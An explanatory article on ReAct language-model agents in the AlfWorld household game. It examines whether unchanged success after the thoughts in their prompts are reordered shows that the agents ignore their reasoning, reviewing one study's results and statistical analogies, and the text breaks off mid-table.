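# Reordering the prompts of language-model agents: what unchanged performance says about the use of reasoning traces

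## What is in an agent's prompt, and what can be reordered?

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. Many agents also write out reasoning between actions, such as what they have found so far, what they still need, and where to look next. Whether this reasoning influences what the agent does is an open question. One way to investigate it is to reorder the reasoning in the agent's prompt and see whether the agent still succeeds as often. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, did this with agents of one popular design. They found little change and interpreted the result as consistent with their view that the agents were not using the reasoning. How much we can conclude from this result depends on what the prompt contains and which part of it they moved.

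### One household task, step by step

Shridhar and colleagues introduced AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, in *ALFWorld* (2020). The game describes a room, sets a goal and accepts short typed commands. The player has to go to a cabinet and open it to find out what is inside, so much of the work is searching.

Several AlfWorld studies use the same worked solution to the goal "put some spraybottle on toilet", which *ReflAct* (2025) includes in full in its appendix. The room has four cabinets, a countertop, two sink basins, a toilet and a few other places. The solution opens with reasoning. The agent has to find a spraybottle, take it and put it on the toilet, so it lists likely places, such as the cabinets and the countertop, and plans to check them one by one, starting with cabinet 1. It then takes an action, "go to cabinet 1", and receives an observation, which is the game's reply,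 listing a cloth, a soap bar and a soap bottle. The agent goes to cabinet 2, finds it closed and opens it, and the game lists a candle and a spraybottle. The agent reasons, "Now I find a spraybottle 2. Next, I need to take it.", and takes the bottle. It then reasons that the bottle has to go on the toilet, walks over and puts it there. The solution contains six actions and three pieces of reasoning. Each piece of reasoning is a thought, and the thoughts together make up the reasoning trace.

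A program sends the model a prompt and the model writes a line. If the line starts with "think:", nothing happens in the game and the program replies "OK." Any other line goes to the game as a command. The program then adds the line and the reply to the end of the prompt and sends the whole thing again. The model therefore reads far more than it writes, about 14 million tokens (word fragments) against 150,000 for 134 AlfWorld tasks, according to Bhambri and colleagues. In this set-up, a thought can affect later actions only as text that the model reads again at the next step.

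### What ReAct added to acting alone

The layout comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a prompting method that combines reasoning and acting in one loop. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately before then. At step *t*, the agent has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ), the observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a set *A* according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). ReAct enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. Picking something from *L* means writing a thought, which doesn't change the game or return any information. It only lengthens the context to *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought), which the model uses to choose its next action.

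The main experiments needed no training. Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model no longer in service, with exemplars, which are solved tasks with a human annotator's thoughts written between the actions. Each AlfWorld prompt held two exemplars of the same type of chore as the task. The annotator added thoughts sparsely, to break the goal into parts, note when a part was done, name the next part, and apply common sense about where objects tend to be.

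Yao and colleagues claimed that interleaving thoughts with actions helps the model form, track and revise a plan. They also claimed that a reader can inspect the trace to understand the basis of the agent's decisions. Good performance is not enough to establish the second claim. If the agent would have taken the same actions whatever the trace contained, then the trace is not their basis, even if it reads sensibly.

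The ReAct paper measured what the thoughts contributed by comparing ReAct with an Act-only baseline, the same agent and exemplars with all thoughts removed. On 134 AlfWorld games, the best ReAct prompt reached 71% success and the best Act-only prompt 45%. The paper also compared the two on the simulated shopping site from *WebShop* (2022), where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits an instruction, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. There, ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of 500 instructions and the Act-only agent on 30.1%.

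One pair of episodes shows what the thoughts were supposed to do. The task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. The Act-only agent picked up the knife, went to a countertop, and tried to clean the knife "with sinkbasin 1" without having gone to the sink. The game returned the message that nothing happens, and the agent repeated the same actions until the episode ended. After taking the knife, the ReAct agent wrote that it next needed to go to the sink basin and clean it, then did so and finished the task.

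The headline gap persists but needs some qualification. Both AlfWorld figures are the best of six prompts. The ReAct average was 57%, and the worst ReAct prompt, at 48%, still beat the best Act-only one. The gain varied by type of chore: 96% against 74% for heating an object, 92% against 88% for moving a single object, and a tie at 41% for moving two. On question answering and fact checking with Wikipedia, ReAct beat acting alone by two points or less. In the appendix, the Act-only prompt printed for the cleaning chore contains one thought, although it is captioned as having none. If the actual runs used that text, the baseline included a little reasoning, but a single sentence seems unlikely to explain much of the gap.

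Yao and colleagues also tried thoughts that only restated the goal and the current sub-goal. Success fell from 71% to 53%. They took this as a sign that the content of the thoughts mattered, in particular the common-sense guesses about where things are and the notes on what to do next. Later work on placebo and reordered thoughts disputes this interpretation.

The layout has stayed in use longer than the model. When playing AlfWorld, the agent in *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) still writes a short reflection naming its current sub-goal before it acts.

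### The demonstrated trace and the generated trace

An agent's prompt contains reasoning from two sources. The demonstrated trace is the reasoning that the prompt's author wrote into the exemplars, and it stays fixed throughout the task. The generated trace is the reasoning that the model writes while working on the new task. When the agent decides whether to open cabinet 2, its prompt contains both traces, but only the generated trace is about the current room and bottle.

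Editing the demonstrated trace may or may not change the generated one. Models copy the style of their exemplars, sometimes very closely. When Bhambri and colleagues replaced the names of things in the exemplars' thoughts with "the object" and "the desired location", an agent tasked with putting a pencil on a shelf wrote that it needed to find "the object", so the edit carried over in full. On the same task with ordinary exemplars, the agent also wrote thoughts with no counterpart in the exemplar printed beside them, such as that shelf 1 was empty and it should try another.

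Copying can even produce nonsense. *Asking Before Acting* (2023) reports that a ReAct agent looking for a spraybottle opened an empty drawer and wrote "Now I find a spraybottle (not). Next, I need to take it." The agent then correctly went to the next drawer, and the paper notes that the inconsistency did not affect this step. The agent wrote the same thing at four drawers in a row before it found the bottle on a dresser. The wording looks like the exemplar's template filled in badly, and the action presumably came from the observation.

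By contrast, an episode from Yao and colleagues shows that text in the generated trace can change what an agent does next. Their agent was failing an AlfWorld task after writing a false thought. A person deleted the false sentence and added hints to a later thought, and the agent changed course and succeeded. Because the hints added new information, the episode doesn't test how the agent treats its own unaided reasoning.

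These are single episodes and therefore weak evidence, but they illustrate a practical point about reordering. If an experimenter reverses the sentences in every demonstrated thought, the model may write its own thoughts in reversed order or in the usual order. If it uses the usual order, the reasoning closest to the decision was never disturbed. The experimenter can only tell which happened by reading the model's output.

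### What can change places

An ordering perturbation changes the order of a prompt's parts but not the parts themselves. A prompt like the one above has at least five kinds of order.

| What moves | Usual order | After reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences within a thought | "Now I find a spraybottle 2. Next, I need to take it." | "Next, I need to take it. Now I find a spraybottle 2." |
| Thoughts among themselves | The thought about taking the bottle precedes the thought about placing it | The two thoughts swap positions and the actions stay put |
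| Thoughts relative to actions | The thought, then "take spraybottle 2 from cabinet 2" | The command, then the thought |
| Exemplars | The spraybottle example, then a second solved task | The second solved task, then the spraybottle example |
| Lists of tools or options | "go to", "take", "put" | "put", "go to", "take" |

These reorderings differ in kind. Swapping two sentences inside a thought keeps the thought between the same observation and the same action. Moving a thought after its action means it can no longer influence that action, only later ones, because a language model writes from left to right. The prompt in *ReAct Meets ActRe* (2024) deliberately places a "reason for the action" after the action.

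Moving all the thoughts to the start of an episode requires rewording them. "Now I find a spraybottle 2" makes no sense before the agent has opened the cabinet, so the experimenter has to change it to something like "Once I find a spraybottle…". This changes the prompt's content as well as its order, so it is no longer strictly an ordering perturbation.

The original ReAct experiments varied the order of exemplars, although Yao and colleagues did not present them that way. They annotated three solved tasks for each type of chore and made six prompts from every ordered pair, so each pair of exemplars appeared in both orders. Success rates across the six prompts ranged from 48% to 71%. This 23-point spread is nearly as wide as the 26-point gap between the best ReAct prompt and the best Act-only prompt. The prompts also differed in which exemplars they contained, so the spread can't be attributed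 to order alone.

Lists are even less connected to the reasoning. The AlfWorld agent in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gets a list of ten skills, from "go to" to "look". Shuffling the list would test how sensitive the agent is to the layout of its prompt, without reordering any of the trace.

### Reliance, usefulness and order-invariance

Three terms separate these questions. The first is reliance, which means that the agent's actions or answers causally depend on the trace, so changing only the trace would change them or make them more or less likely. Dependence counts as reliance whether or not it helps the agent. For example, an agent that reads "the spraybottle is in the garbage can" in its own trace and therefore keeps returning to the garbage can relies heavily on the trace, even though this hurts its performance.

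Usefulness is the gain in task success that the trace brings. Writing *S* for the success rate,

usefulness = *S*(with trace) − *S*(Act-only).

For the best PaLM prompts, the difference is 71 − 45 = 26 points on AlfWorld and about 10 on WebShop. Usefulness can be zero or negative even when an agent relies strongly on its traces, because they may help on some tasks but mislead it on as many or more.

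Order-invariance, or indifference to ordering, is performance that stays the same, within a stated margin δ, under an ordering perturbation:

|*S*(original order) − *S*(new order)| < δ.

This statement is about success rates. Drawing a conclusion from it about whether an agent relies on its reasoning traces requires an argument that specifies which trace was moved and in which of the ways above.

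A reordering test is appealing because it disturbs the trace without deleting information, whereas an Act-only baseline removes both the reasoning and the facts in it. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) gave this reason in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, the preprint of the reordering study. They argued that reversing the steps of a thought does not change its information content, so any change in success should come from the order.

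## What did the reordering experiment on ReAct agents do and find?

Bhambri and colleagues made twelve edits to the standard ReAct prompt and measured how often agents succeeded after each one. One edit, which they call Order, rearranged the sentences inside the thoughts. All twelve edits changed only the exemplars, leaving the new task, the game and the program that passes text between the game and the model as they were in the original ReAct code. Order therefore rearranged only the demonstrated trace, and the model could write its generated trace in any order.

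### Models and tasks

The models date from 2023 and 2024. The main AlfWorld results cover OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Instruct and two versions of GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The GPT-3.5 models attempted 134 tasks each. GPT-4 and Opus attempted only 60, ten for each of the six types of chore, to save money. The temperature was 0, which makes a model always pick its most probable next token, and each line could have at most 100 tokens.

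The study started from the code in Yao's *ReAct Prompting* (2023), which ends an episode after 49 lines from the model. Thoughts and commands each take up a line, so an agent that writes more thoughts has fewer commands left for searching.

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B scored zero on AlfWorld with every prompt, including the ordinary ones. The game couldn't parse GPT-4o's commands because the model put justifications in front of them. The Claude models also scored zero until the authors added an instruction to give one action at a time, always start with the action, and include no extra information. Taken literally, this instruction leaves little room for thoughts, and the paper doesn't report how many Opus wrote. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to 1%, so the authors left it out for the GPT models.

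### What the Order prompt changed

The paper defines the edit as reversing the chain of sub-tasks in a thought, so that *S*₁ → *S*₂ → … → *S*ₙ becomes *S*ₙ → … → *S*₁. The prompt printed in the appendix follows this definition only loosely. It shows a solved task, with four thoughts, in which an agent has to find an apple and put it on a side table.

| Thought about | Usual wording | Wording in Order |
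|---|---|---|
| The goal | "I need to find and take an apple, then put it in sidetable" | The agent needs to put an apple in the side table, "for which" it needs to find and take one |
| The search | "First I need to find an apple", then a list of likely places, then "starting with fridge 1" | The list in a new order, then "First I need to find an apple", then "starting with fridge 1" |
| Taking the apple | "Now I find an apple (3). Next, I need to take it." | "Next, I need to take the apple. Now I find an apple (3)." |
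| Placing the apple | "Now I find an apple (3)", then "Next, I need to put it in/on sidetable 1" | "Next, I need to put the apple in/on sidetable 1", then "Now I find an apple (3)" |

Only the thoughts about taking and placing the apple are true reversals. They keep the words "Now" and "Next", so a reader can easily work out the intended order. The goal thought is reworded, and "for which" shows that finding the apple comes before putting it down. In the search thought, the last sentence stays last.

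Reordering the list of places may be the most disruptive change. In the usual exemplar, the demonstrated search follows the list exactly, from the fridge to the three dining tables, the side table, the countertop, the sink basin and the garbage can, where the apple is. The Order list begins with the side table, but the demonstrated agent still follows the old route. The list in the thought no longer matches the order of the actions, although "starting with fridge 1" still gives the correct first move.

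The rest of the prompt stays in its normal order, including the commands and the game's replies, and each thought still comes just before the action it concerns. For example, the thought about taking the apple still comes between the observation that reveals the apple and the command to take it. An agent could learn the whole procedure from the commands without reading any of the thoughts.

The base ReAct prompt printed in the paper has two thoughts and the Order prompt has four, but the base runs probably used four as well. Yao's code contains both a two-thought and a four-thought version of this exemplar, and its AlfWorld program loads the four-thought one. Bhambri and colleagues also print an ordinary ReAct episode in which the agent opens by restating the goal, which only the four-thought version demonstrates. The printed base prompt is therefore probably the wrong version. If the base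 runs did use it, Order doubled the number of thoughts as well as rearranging them.

The Order prompt also adds an "OK." that is missing after one thought in the original exemplar. *StateAct* (2024), which reused the ReAct exemplars for a different agent, reports fixing minor errors in them too. The missing "OK." seems unlikely to matter much, but these models were sensitive to other small changes.

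### The scores

The table gives the percentage of AlfWorld tasks that each agent completed. The placebo condition replaced every thought in the exemplars with a suggestion to take a deep breath and work on the problem step by step.

| Model | Tasks | Act-only | ReAct | Order | Placebo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 134 | 34.3 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 134 | 44.0 | 50.7 | 42.5 | 41.0 |
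| GPT-4-0613 | 60 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 |

Under Order, GPT-3.5-Turbo completed one more task and GPT-4-0613 two more, while Opus completed four fewer of its 60 tasks and GPT-3.5-Instruct about eleven fewer of its 134. "Little change" is a fair description of GPT-3.5-Turbo's result but understates GPT-3.5-Instruct's drop of 8.2 points.

That loss differs between the two versions of the study. The Order score is 42.5 in both, but the preprint by Verma and colleagues gives GPT-3.5-Instruct's ordinary ReAct score as 44.7, which would make the loss only 2.2 points. The journal's 95% confidence interval for the Order score runs from 32.8 to 52.2, which includes both baselines.

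The journal version has a separate row for an older GPT-4 model, GPT-4-0314, with 23.3% for ReAct, 30% for Order and no Act-only score. The preprint lists the same figures under GPT-4, but its appendix identifies the model as GPT-4-0613. In the journal version, the two GPT-4 models have identical scores for Order, the placebo and two other edits. With 60 tasks this could be coincidence, or the authors may have carried some figures over from one row to the other. Order scores slightly higher than ReAct in both rows, but it seems safer to treat them as one piece of evidence about GPT-4.

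By far the largest difference in the table is between Act-only and ReAct for GPT-4-0613. This model completed 70% of the tasks with no thoughts in its exemplars, but only 26.7% with ordinary ReAct thoughts. Rearranging the thoughts raised this by only about three points. Thoughts also lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate by 6.7 points, but raised GPT-3.5-Instruct's by 6.7 and Opus's by 13.3. In the original experiments with PaLM, thoughts had raised the success rate by 26 points.

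The reordering study's ReAct baselines are low for this prompt. Yao reports 78.4% on AlfWorld using the released code with text-davinci-002, an earlier OpenAI model, and no model in the study came close to that with ReAct. Bhambri and colleagues take the gap as a sign that ReAct's benefits don't carry over to newer models. Some of the gap may come from formatting, given how GPT-4o and the Claude models failed.

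### Moving and replacing the thoughts

Two other edits moved the thoughts. One merged all of an exemplar's thoughts into a single thought at the start, reworded to make sense before the search. The other did the same and also replaced names with general phrases such as "the object". Two further edits put mistakes into the demonstrated actions, with or without explanations.

| Model | ReAct | Thoughts merged at start | Merged, names removed | Failures | Failures explained |
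|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 41.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 50.7 | 61.9 | 50.7 | 47.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 26.6 | 60.0 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 53.3 | 30.0 |

Merging the thoughts raised success by 11 to 19 points for the three GPT models and lowered it by about 7 for Opus. The authors conclude that interleaving thoughts with actions isn't what makes ReAct work. These changes are much larger than those under Order, so the placement of reasoning in the exemplars strongly affected the GPT agents' success.

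The pencil-and-shelf episodes in the appendix suggest one reason. With the ordinary prompt, the agent kept writing new thoughts about unsuitable shelves, then considered a desk instead, and failed, but with the merged prompt it wrote one plan at the start and succeeded. Every thought uses one of the agent's 49 lines, so planning once also leaves more lines for acting.

All four models did better when the merged thought included names. Bhambri and colleagues attribute this to the more useful, targeted information that specific names provide. Their explanation implies that the content of the thoughts helped, which is in tension with their broader conclusion that content matters little.

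The failure edit inserts two commands that can't work. In the apple exemplar, the agent tries to close a cabinet while standing at the fridge, and later tries to put the apple on the side table before picking it up. The game replies both times that nothing happens. The printed prompt for this edit contains no thoughts, so Act-only is the closest comparison. Compared with Act-only, demonstrating mistakes raised the scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo by 9 points, GPT-3.5-Instruct by 3 and Opus by 10, and lowered GPT-4-0613's score by 10. The paper mostly compares the edit with ReAct, and against that baseline GPT-4-0613 appears to gain 33 points. Most of that gain probably comes from the absence of thoughts in the prompt.

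The explained version adds a short, accurate thought after each mistake, for example that nothing happened because the agent doesn't have the apple. These thoughts, two per exemplar, are the only difference in the printed exemplar. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct each lost about 2 points, but the added thoughts seem to have lowered Opus's score from 53.3% to 30%. GPT-4-0613 fell by a similar amount to Opus, although its score for explained failures is one of the four that match the older GPT-4's.

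Placebo thoughts also had mixed effects. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-0613 did slightly better with them than with real thoughts, while GPT-3.5-Instruct lost almost 10 points. Opus, which had improved the most with real thoughts, also had the largest drop when placebo thoughts replaced them, losing 26.6 points, a decline that the authors acknowledge.

The appendix includes thoughts that agents generated with the ordinary prompt and with five of the edits, but not with the Order edit, so readers can't check whether the agents reversed their own sentences. The agents probably copied the reversed style to some extent, since the authors write that the models replicate the steps shown in their exemplars.

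### Changing the solved tasks

Success fell most when the exemplars showed a different type of chore. When both exemplars came from another type, it dropped to 1.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 5.2% for GPT-3.5-Instruct, 3.3% for GPT-4-0613 and 6.6% for Opus. The authors consider this a key result. They conclude that the agents depend on close similarity between exemplar and task, and that they succeed by approximate retrieval, meaning that they adapt a solution given in the prompt.

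A more mundane explanation for part of the collapse is that an agent could know an egg had to go in the microwave but not know how to word the command. The prompt doesn't list the valid commands, so agents can learn their wording only from the exemplars. Agents with a heating task saw two examples of moving an object, neither of which needs a command such as "heat egg 2 with microwave 1".

The results with one matching and one mismatched exemplar fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 28.3% and Opus 60%, both slightly above their ordinary ReAct scores. GPT-4-0613 slipped to 20%. GPT-3.5-Instruct fell much further, to 17.9%, so a missing command can't fully explain the results.

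Another edit replaced the names of objects and places in the exemplars with synonyms. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 1.6% and GPT-4-0613 to 10%, while GPT-3.5-Instruct and Opus lost 3 and 7 points. The printed prompt suggests that an automatic find-and-replace went wrong. Replacing "pen" turned the command "open" into "oballpointpen", and replacing "pot" with "saucepan" turned "potato" into "saucepanato". If the runs used this text, any agent that copied the demonstrated command for opening a fridge would have failed to open it, and the low scores would be weak evidence about the effect of synonyms.

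The researchers also tried six exemplars, one for each type of chore. They always put the one matching the current task last because this worked better with GPT-3.5-Turbo than putting it first or fourth. They don't give the scores for the other positions, but the order of exemplars mattered enough to affect their design, even though the order of sentences within thoughts made little difference to the same model.

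The authors didn't run Order on WebShop, the simulated shopping site. The other edits scored about the same as ReAct or better there, and they cite this as support for their argument. However, no prompt succeeded more than 9% of the time, compared with 40% for ReAct in the original paper. GPT-4-0613 solved two of 50 shopping tasks with ReAct and three with placebo thoughts. With so few successes, even a harmful edit could hardly lower the score. The authors suggest that their randomly chosen shopping instructions had less in common with the exemplars than the original paper's instructions did.

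### What the authors inferred

Bhambri and colleagues considered three possible sources of ReAct's success: the interleaving of thoughts with actions, the content of the thoughts, and the similarity of the exemplars to the task. They rejected the first two and attributed the success to similarity. They advise practitioners against putting effort into elaborate reasoning traces for particular problems.

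The placebo and failure edits provide most of the evidence about content. The authors argue that if task-specific reasoning drove success, then success should decline when the exemplars only point out past mistakes, and collapse when the thoughts contain nothing relevant. Instead, the GPT models other than GPT-3.5-Instruct mostly did as well as they did with ReAct, or better. The authors say that this refutes the ReAct paper's claim about why ReAct performs well.

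They also report that the command right after a generated thought was often invalid, 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and about 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. They interpret this as an inability to put thoughts into practice.

The authors discuss the Order result in only two sentences, after their main argument. Having argued that the trace affects performance only slightly, they write that this "explains the indifference to Order perturbation as well". They reason that if "the LLM is not utilizing the reasoning trace for decision making", changing the trace's order would not affect performance. The wording is almost the same in the preprint by Verma and colleagues. In both versions, the authors use disuse of the trace to explain the Order result, but they don't claim that this result alone proves disuse.

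When they introduce the edit, they give another reason to expect it not to matter: an agent should be invariant to the syntax of a trace as long as its meaning stays the same. By that reasoning, an agent that reads and understands its exemplars should also pass the test.

### Replies and newer agents

After the preprint, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in May 2025. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the reordering result or repeated the Order edit on newer agents. Later papers use ReAct as a baseline on AlfWorld, and their scores are relevant to the study's other findings.

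*ReflAct* found that ReAct agents outperformed agents without thoughts. Its experiments included GPT-4o, the model that scored zero in the reordering study. Thoughts that only stated the goal or the current situation did worse than ordinary ReAct thoughts. Both results are evidence against the idea that thoughts are useless to agents in general, though neither came from changing the order of the thoughts.

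Formatting problems have persisted. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), a ReAct agent using the open-weight model Qwen3-235B completed 61% of the 134 AlfWorld tasks. The paper gives no ReAct scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1, because both got stuck repeating commands that the game didn't recognise.

Newer models also don't come close to a perfect score with plain ReAct. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports 44.0% for DeepSeek-V4 and 53.5% for Qwen3.6-35B, about the same range as GPT-3.5-Instruct and Opus in 2024. DeepSeek-V4 reached 91.8% on the same benchmark with a search method, so its low ReAct score doesn't mean the tasks were too hard for it. If the Order edit were repeated on these agents, their scores would have plenty of room to rise or fall.

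## Does unchanged performance show that the agent ignores its reasoning?

Unchanged performance is only weak evidence that an agent ignores its reasoning, because an agent that uses its reasoning could easily pass the same test. The simplest version of the argument has three steps:

1. If an agent doesn't use its reasoning trace, reordering the trace won't change its success rate.
2. Reordering the trace didn't change its success rate.
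3. So the agent doesn't use its reasoning trace.

Unchanged performance after reordering the prompt doesn't prove that the agent ignores its reasoning. An agent that ignored its reasoning would perform the same, but so might one that used it. Inferring disuse from unchanged performance is therefore an example of affirming the consequent. Similarly, if someone shuffles a recipe's ingredient list and the cake comes out the same, the cook may have ignored the list, but a cook who followed it closely would have made the same cake, since the ingredients are the same in any order.

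Bhambri and colleagues don't make this mistake outright, since they rely mainly on other edits to argue that the agent ignores its reasoning. The Order result could still support their view as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. That is a reasonable way to argue, but it works only if the evidence would be surprising under those rivals.

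Unchanged performance is unsurprising if the agent understands the trace, which is the main rival explanation, because the paper itself says such an agent should perform the same after the reordering. The paper also justifies the test by noting that language models are susceptible to minor changes in syntax. A drop in performance would therefore have looked like brittleness, and no drop looks like a sign that the agent ignores the trace, so it is hard to see which result would have counted in ReAct's favour.

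### Three hypotheses and what the result does to them

At least three hypotheses are worth comparing. The agent may ignore the trace. It may use the trace's content but not its order, as a cook uses an ingredient list. Or it may use both, as a cook uses the numbered steps of a recipe.

The calculation below uses invented numbers for illustration. The prior is how probable each hypothesis seems before the experiment. The next column gives the probability of seeing no change in success if that hypothesis is true. For an agent that ignores its trace, this is 0.95 rather than 1 because scores vary by luck.

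| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of no change | Product | Probability after seeing no change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trace ignored | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.36 |
| Content used, order not used | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.57 |
| Order used | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.08 |

Bayes' rule divides each product by the sum of all three, 0.795. The probability that the agent ignores the trace rises from 0.30 to 0.285 / 0.795 ≈ 0.36. Most of the probability that "order used" loses goes to "content used, order not used", which had a larger prior than disuse and makes the result almost as likely.

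Unchanged performance is still weak evidence of disuse when the numbers are changed. Even if the result ruled out "order used" completely, the probability of disuse would rise only to 0.39. For someone who starts out fairly convinced of disuse, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result raises that probability only from 0.6 to 0.66.

A change in success would have been far more informative. With the original priors, it would have lowered the probability of disuse from 0.30 to 0.07 and raised that of "order used" to 0.68. Unchanged success therefore gives some support to disuse, but it also supports the hypothesis that the agent uses the content without the order.

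The figure of 0.30 for "order used" is probably too low, which overstates how informative the test is, because an agent that depends on the order of its own thoughts may still have written them in the usual order. Raising the figure to 0.80 to allow for this gives a probability of disuse of 0.32, close to its starting value.

The calculation also assumes that performance did not change, but the data are too noisy to establish that. Claude 3 Opus completed 30 of 60 tasks under Order, with a published 95% confidence interval of 40.2% to 59.8%. That width is correct for 100 tasks, and all the published intervals appear to assume 100 tasks regardless of how many the model attempted. For 60 tasks, the interval would be about 37% to 63%, which is consistent with a substantial loss or even a small gain relative to ordinary ReAct's 56.6%.

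### How an agent can rely on a trace and still be order-invariant

The words "Now" and "Next" still show the intended order of the reversed thoughts. Common sense would probably be enough to work out the order without those words, because an agent has to find an apple before taking it.

Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, measured how much difference such cues make. They trained a language model to put scrambled sentences back in order. Its accuracy was 0.948 on sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam could be doing the throwing, and 0.506 on sentences like "Sam beats John", where either person could have beaten the other. "Next, I need to take the apple. Now I find an apple" is much more like the sentence about the rock, so an agent could understand it and act on it as if it had not been reordered.

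A second possibility is that the prompt contains the same information in more than one place. The edit left the demonstrated commands unchanged, and they also show that finding comes before taking and taking before placing.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient without the others. Removing one of them doesn't change the effect, even though it was a real cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that experiments on neural networks systematically miss such causes because redundancy is very common inside the networks. It also discusses preemption, in which a backup cause acts only when the usual cause is absent. For example, an agent might normally follow its thoughts but use the demonstrated commands when the thoughts look garbled. Its success rate would then stay the same under Order, even though it had been using the thoughts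 before.

Sometimes the order of the content doesn't matter. For example, the exemplar's thought lists fridges, tables and a garbage can as places where apples tend to be. An agent that checks every place on the list will find the apple whichever place comes first.

The order of the reasoning trace could even control what the agent does without affecting how often it succeeds. In the demonstrated solution, the apple is in the last place on the list, the garbage can, and the whole chore takes twelve commands. An agent that searched the list backwards would look there first and need only four. Both agents would finish well within the limit of 49 lines and count as successes, so the success rate would not show that the order of the trace had determined the agent's route.

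Success rates can also hide changes that cancel out. GPT-3.5-Turbo completed 37 of 134 tasks with ordinary ReAct and 38 under Order. The 38 could be the same 37 tasks plus one more, or a set that has little in common with the first. The paper reports rates, so a reader can't tell whether Order did nothing or helped on some tasks and hurt on about as many others.

Finally, the edit may be a weak test. For decision-making tasks, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared inserting text that the model hadn't written into its reasoning with letting the model regenerate its reasoning and picking a version with the desired property. Inserted text had smaller and less stable effects. A model may also restate a step after an experimenter deletes it, so *Thought Branches* counts how many regenerations it takes before a sentence's content disappears for good. The comparison is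 loose because those experiments concern reasoning that a model generates, while the Order edit changed exemplars. Still, a small effect from a hand-made edit is a poor guide to how much the reasoning matters.

### An older version of the test

Statisticians have been scrambling the inputs of prediction models for decades, and they ran into similar problems. In permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, the analyst shuffles one input of a trained model across cases and measures how much worse the predictions get. For example, if a model predicts who will be promoted from age and wealth, the analyst shuffles the wealth figures among the people, leaves the ages alone and counts the extra errors.

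Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned this into a measure called model reliance:

MR = (expected loss with the input scrambled) / (expected loss with the input intact).

Loss measures error. A value of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the model's error, and a value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the input. The value can fall below 1 if the model treats an input as a sign of promotion when it is a sign of the opposite, because scrambling that input removes a source of mistakes.

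In this framework, a value of 1 can mean "no reliance" because the scrambling must remove all the information the input carries about the outcome. Verma and colleagues chose the Order edit because it leaves the trace's information content intact, so an unchanged score after that edit doesn't support the conclusion that the agent doesn't rely on the trace.

Redundancy also makes reliance hard to measure in statistics. Age and wealth tend to rise together, so a model could predict promotions well by relying on either. Fisher and colleagues therefore define a conditional version, which scrambles wealth only among people of the same age. This measures how much the model relies on what wealth adds beyond age, so the result tends to be lower when age predicts wealth more closely. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that conditional scrambling can substantially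 underestimate an input's importance for this reason. The Order edit resembles the conditional version because each reversed thought still sits beside its matching command. At best, it tests whether the order of the thoughts adds anything to the order of the commands.

Unrestricted scrambling can also cause the opposite error, making an input look more important than it is. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, attribute this to extrapolation. Shuffling one of two related inputs creates combinations that were absent from the training data, and the model may predict poorly on them for reasons that have little to do with the input's importance. In their example, a model uses both sex and pregnancy, and scrambling pregnancy means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

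They tested this on simulated data with ten inputs whose true importance they knew. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked both above three others that were just as important. This happened with random forests and neural networks, but simple linear models ranked the inputs correctly.

The same thing could happen to an agent. People rarely write "Next, I need to take the apple. Now I find an apple", so a model may handle it badly just because it is odd. If success falls, the agent may have failed to follow the reasoning, or the strange text may have disrupted its output in another way, such as by making it copy the command format less reliably. Even if GPT-3.5-Instruct's loss of 8.2 points under Order isn't noise, it could be because the model used the order of the thoughts or because it reacted to awkward prose.

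### Reliance and usefulness in the study's own results

The other edits in the reordering study help distinguish between the hypotheses. The table below gives changes in AlfWorld success, in percentage points. The first column of figures is usefulness, the ReAct score minus the Act-only score. The other two give the change when Order or placebo thoughts replaced the ordinary ones.

| Model | Adding ordinary thoughts | Reordering them | Replacing them with placebos |
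|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −6.7 | +0.7 | +2.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | +6.7 | −8.2 | −9.7 |
| GPT-4-0613 | −43.3 | +3.3 | +9.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +13.3 | −6.6 | −26.6 |

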